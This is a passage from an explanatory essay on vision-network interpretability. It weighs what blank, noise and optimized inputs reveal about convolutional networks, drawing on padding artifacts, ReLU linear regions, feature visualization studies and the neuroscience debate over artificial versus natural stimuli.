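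The padding artifact had also made the layer's response appear to develop over time. With the edge units included, activity in the layer rose during the first frames in the same way for every stimulus, but without them it hardly changed after the first step.

The sampling method may have made the group look larger than it was. The researchers took 2,000 units from each layer, 50 from each of 40 feature maps, and favored maps and units with high maximum responses. Units that padding drives to high values are more likely to be sampled this way. Random sampling gave similar results in a later layer, but the published comparison does not cover the eighth layer.

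The evidence is also indirect, because the stimuli were moving gratings and flow patterns rather than natural images. The researchers ran a 100-second natural video only to check that it produced activations of similar size. The model had learned from natural video, so the filters responsible for the artifact came from ordinary training. Repeating the central sampling with the natural video would show whether the group of unselective units appears there too.

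According to *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, an attention layer, which weights some positions more than others, appears to remove the artifact before the recurrent stage, where the model combines information over time. A convolution at the end of that stage appears to reintroduce it. The final readout reads only central positions, so the artifact does not reach the predicted nerve cell activity.

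## What artificial inputs cannot show

The training loss corrects how a classifier processes photographs, but not how it processes blank images, noise or a lone object on a plain background. These baseline inputs lie far from the training data, so the network may process them differently from photographs. This possibility is a serious problem for some findings but hardly matters for others.

### One image tests one linear piece

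Once it is clear which ReLU units are on, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) defines an input's activation pattern as the list of units that are on and off, and a linear region as the set of all inputs that share a pattern. For every input with pattern $a$, the network computes

$$f(x)=V_a\,x+c_a,$$

with one matrix $V_a$ and one list of constants $c_a$. The definition concerns fully connected networks, but a convolution is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero or shared, so it applies here too.

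Take a network that reads two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Unit A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$, unit B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$, and the output is $3A+B$.

| Pixels | Units that are on | Formula in that region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | B | $x_1+x_2+1$ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | B | $x_1+x_2+1$ | 3 |
| −1, −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | A and B | $4x_1-2x_2-2$ | 6 |

No constant input can switch on unit A, because the two pixels cancel and leave −1. From constant inputs alone, a researcher would conclude that brightening the second pixel never lowers the output, but it does at the edge in the last row.

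An image of zeros gives even less information about the weights of its region, since $f(0)=c_a$ whatever $V_a$ is. Constant inputs also produce unusual patterns of active units. In the first layer of VGG-16, a constant 224-pixel image switches all 49,284 interior units in each of the 64 maps on or off together, whereas a photograph normally switches some on and others off. Noise also gives a mixture, but it lacks the contours and textures that deeper units learned to combine. Averaging over many noise images covers many regions, but photographs may lie in none of them.

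A network can process two inputs the same way even when their activation patterns differ. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that neighboring regions can share one linear function, for example when an entire layer outputs zero. Even when the functions differ, the difference can be slight. Researchers therefore have to measure how differently a network processes artificial and natural images, rather than infer it from the patterns.

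### Optimized images and photographs, layer by layer

Feature visualization starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit. The resulting image is artificial but far from blank. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether Inception-V1 processes these images the same way it processes photographs. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

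The researchers drew ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualizations for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified. In each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two images. They did this for two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). The normalized similarity is

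$$s=\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, $s$ stayed near 0, meaning that the photographs had about as little in common with visualizations of their own class as with photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity increased in the last third, partly because the researchers had optimized each visualization to activate a last-layer unit.

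The score is sensitive where the two reference values are close. If they differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves $s$ by half its range. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the difference was below 0.01, smoothed the curve over seven layers and got the same result with two other similarity measures. The comparison covers only one network and ten classes.

It also covers only optimized images. Blank images and noise have no class, so the score does not apply to them directly, but a simplified input can have a class. For example, "traffic light" is an ImageNet class, so a researcher could compare a traffic light on a gray background with photographs of traffic lights in the same way. A low score in the middle layers would be a reason not to use the simplified input to explain how those layers process street scenes.

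Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose behavior on artificial images is unrelated to their behavior on photographs. They added units to one layer of a ResNet-50 and set their biases so low that only the very strong activations caused by optimized images could switch them on. The visualizations of all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not change. A plain gray image would probably not trigger the added units. The construction proves that the two behaviors can be unrelated, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

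### Two units with the same extremes

*Don't trust your eyes* establishes a theoretical limit on how much a unit's extremes reveal about the rest of its behavior. A researcher who knows which images give the lowest and highest activation, and both values, can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error without further knowledge of the function the unit computes, even if that function is known to be piecewise linear or to increase steadily.

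The proof constructs two functions that share their extremes. With a single input between 0 and 1, they can look like this:

| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that rises late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit that rises early | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.5, one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher also cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

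This is a worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such functions. They also discuss experiments in which people used visualizations to judge, better than chance, which of two photographs produced the stronger activation.

The same reasoning applies to baseline inputs. Black, gray and white images give three values of a unit's activation, and many functions agree on those three images and differ on photographs. But the theorem assumes that the researcher knows little about the function. Someone who traces a border pattern to padding knows that the filter applies the same weights everywhere and that the values outside the map are zeros, which is enough to predict some effects for any image.

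### Outputs that drift toward a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied how a network's output changes as its inputs become less like the training data. They compared the output with the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%.

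The experiments used eight datasets, three training losses, ResNet and VGG-style networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifted images included noisy, blurred and rotated versions of familiar ones, as well as sketches and other artistic renditions. To measure the shift in images, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new images from the training images. Its average confidence is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For classification, they measured the distance between the network's prediction $p$ and the constant solution $q$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

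$$\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

With ten equally common classes, the distance is 2.30 for a fully confident prediction and 0 for an even spread. It generally fell as the shift increased, and the trend was similar for all three losses.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how a layer computes $W\phi+b$ from the previous layer's features $\phi$. Training leaves the weights $W$ sensitive mainly to the combinations of features that training images produce. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and a bias of 0.5 outputs 6.5 for features of (3, 3, 0, 0), but only the bias, 0.5, for the equally large features (0, 0, 3, 3). The next layer then receives smaller features, and this shrinking can continue from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output.

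The measurements fit this account. In later layers, the size of $W\phi$ fell as the researchers rotated digits further or added more noise, and less of $\phi$ lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. When they set a late layer's features to zero, so that the output depended only on the biases, the output came close to the optimal constant solution. The trends in feature size and direction also appeared in a ResNet-50 tested on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes, and in small networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

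Kang and colleagues found that the features of shifted images shrink in later layers. A blank image's features may shrink too, but that is an extrapolation. If they do, an artifact's size on a blank image is a poor guide to its size on a photograph, because zero padding has less effect where the feature map's values are small.

A nearly constant output may also help explain why DenseNet-201 assigned a million noise images to only two ImageNet classes in Borji and Lin's experiments. If every image gives one class a probability of 0.12% and the others about 0.10%, the network predicts that class every time without responding strongly to the noise. Counting the predictions for each class cannot distinguish this from high confidence.

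Noise can also enlarge the features. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, enlarged the network's features and moved its output away from the constant solution toward higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Images deliberately altered to make a digit classifier err also produced larger features.

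*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) appears to predict the opposite of a drift. The two findings are compatible if "far" means something different in each. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that the predictions of fully connected ReLU networks approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. If the gap between two class scores grows by 0.1 with each step outward, the leading class has a probability of 52% after one step and 99.995% after 100. But a white pixel has a red value of only 2.25 after ResNet-50's preprocessing, and no ordinary image can go much higher. Baseline inputs differ from photographs in content, but their pixel values stay within the usual range.

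### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) plotted a ResNet-50's activations just before the output for ordinary and altered photographs. Photographs with all their pixel values scaled up or down lay among the ordinary ones, but photographs with added Gaussian noise did not align well with them. The plot used cosine similarity, which favors scaled images because it ignores the overall size of the activations. In a network without biases, multiplying every pixel by a positive number would not change the cosine.

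*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* found that activations in its model of mouse vision were similar in size for artificial stimuli and natural video throughout the network. This rules out the possibility that the artificial stimuli barely activated the model. It does not show whether the same units were active, which Geirhos and colleagues measure with rank correlations.

Even a match in the final representation can mislead. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas, changed one color value of one pixel at a time, and kept each change that made the network's representation more similar to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas still looked blank apart from a few colored dots. The table shows how often the network then ranked the intended target first among 1,000.

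| Network and target | Values changed | Intended target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, names of ImageNet classes | 0.29% | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, captions of photographs | 0.28% | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, averages of class photographs | 0.61% | 85.8% |

When the researchers gradually blended a dotted canvas into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often fell sharply and recovered only near the photograph. They conclude that the two images match the target in different ways. Unedited canvases and random dots did not have this effect, so the networks do not treat an ordinary blank image as a picture of something. These networks are also transformers, so the experiment does not show how often a convolutional network would behave this way.

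A strong response to an artificial input is not good evidence that the network is processing it normally. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) found that an optimized image activated the face area of a model of the human brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face, but cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

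One way to address the problem is to make artificial images more like photographs inside the network. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that the distribution of activations in each channel matches that of a set of reference photographs, rather than maximizing one unit's activation. In a ResNet-50, matching the outputs of only the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images. People found the images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. But the method sorts each channel's activations before comparing them, which discards their positions, so a match does not show that border patterns are realistic. It also puts photographic content back into the image, which defeats the purpose of a baseline input.

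### The same dispute in visual neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to study vision with simple artificial stimuli or with natural scenes. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues for artificial stimuli because they make it easier to identify what a cell is responding to. The parts of a natural image are correlated in complex and poorly understood ways, so when a cell responds to a scene, the cause may be one feature or another that usually accompanies it. Correcting for these correlations requires assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. With a bar or a grating, the experimenter can change one property at a time.

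Rust and Movshon support this with the history of research on the primary visual cortex, the first visual area of the cortex. Early models of its cells passed the image through one or two filters and a threshold. Later work added more filters, controls that adjust a cell's sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adaptation to recent stimulation, suppression by surrounding parts of the image, and more realistic spike timing. Researchers discovered all of these with artificial stimuli. In their view, natural images are for testing a finished model, and if the model fails, only a controlled stimulus can show which mechanism is missing.

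With the traffic-light detector, for example, the image of zeros separated the effect of the road from that of the padding, which averaging more road scenes would not have done.

Felsen and Dan (2005) argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal encounters, and simple stimuli alone may not be enough for that. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found some support for this argument in *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*. They identified the features that cells in the visual cortex respond to, then measured the cells' sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random stimuli. Complex cells, which tolerate changes in a feature's position, were markedly more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells, which resemble a single filter followed by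 a ReLU, were not. The effect came from the phases of natural images, which is how their wave components line up to form edges and other structures. The response to the right feature can therefore be unrepresentative when noise surrounds it.

The two sides agree that a model should ultimately be tested on whether it predicts responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review by eight researchers including Dan and Rust, proposes this test. Rust and Movshon also accept natural stimuli for exploring higher visual areas whose circuitry is unknown, where such stimuli may be the only way to begin. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* (Victor, 2026) explains why those areas are harder to study. Noise works for cells in the retina and primary visual cortex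 that respond to a broad range of patterns, but a cell in a later area may respond to so few images that noise practically never includes one. The same problem arises with the rarely firing filters described under random inputs.

The case for artificial inputs is stronger for artificial networks in one respect, because researchers can read the weights and change the padding, which they can't do in an animal. But deep units are more like cells in the later visual areas, and in AlexNet the best simple shapes activated them far less than the best photographs did. The traffic-light study followed the procedure that Rust and Movshon recommend, using an image of zeros to find a possible blind spot and a road scene to confirm it.

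### Which findings survive the objection

Padding, stride and dilation act on every input. A weight that falls on a padded zero contributes nothing, whether the input is a photograph or a blank image. The linear region an input falls in affects which units pass the effect on, but not where the layer places its zeros or which cells a filter reads.

| Finding from a baseline input | Does it carry over to photographs? |
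|---|---|
| Padding cannot influence a cell beyond a certain distance from the border | Yes, because filter width, stride and dilation set the limit |
| A strided layer never uses the zeros on one side | Yes, at the same image size |
| A dilated filter spreads a response to cells a fixed distance apart | The spacing does, but a ReLU can remove some of the copies |
| The border is brighter than the interior | Not necessarily, because the sign and size depend on the image |
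| A filter is inactive or treats all positions alike | Not necessarily, because other images can activate it |
| A unit represents a certain shape or object | Only as a hypothesis to test on photographs |
| An artifact reduces accuracy | No, this requires a test on the task itself |

Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. A pattern in the response to a constant input proves that the network can produce that pattern without a scene, but a flat map may only mean that the filter's weights sum to zero, that the noise never reached the filter's threshold, or that the background kept the filter inactive.

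A claim about what a unit represents, such as that it detects curves, gains support if it correctly predicts which photographs activate the unit strongly, weakly or not at all.

To find out how much an artifact matters, a researcher has to change its cause and measure performance on natural images. The effect can differ widely between tasks. Replacing the padding for ResNet-50's padding-aware filters changed few of the labels checked, but retraining the traffic-light detector with symmetric padding made it clearly more precise.
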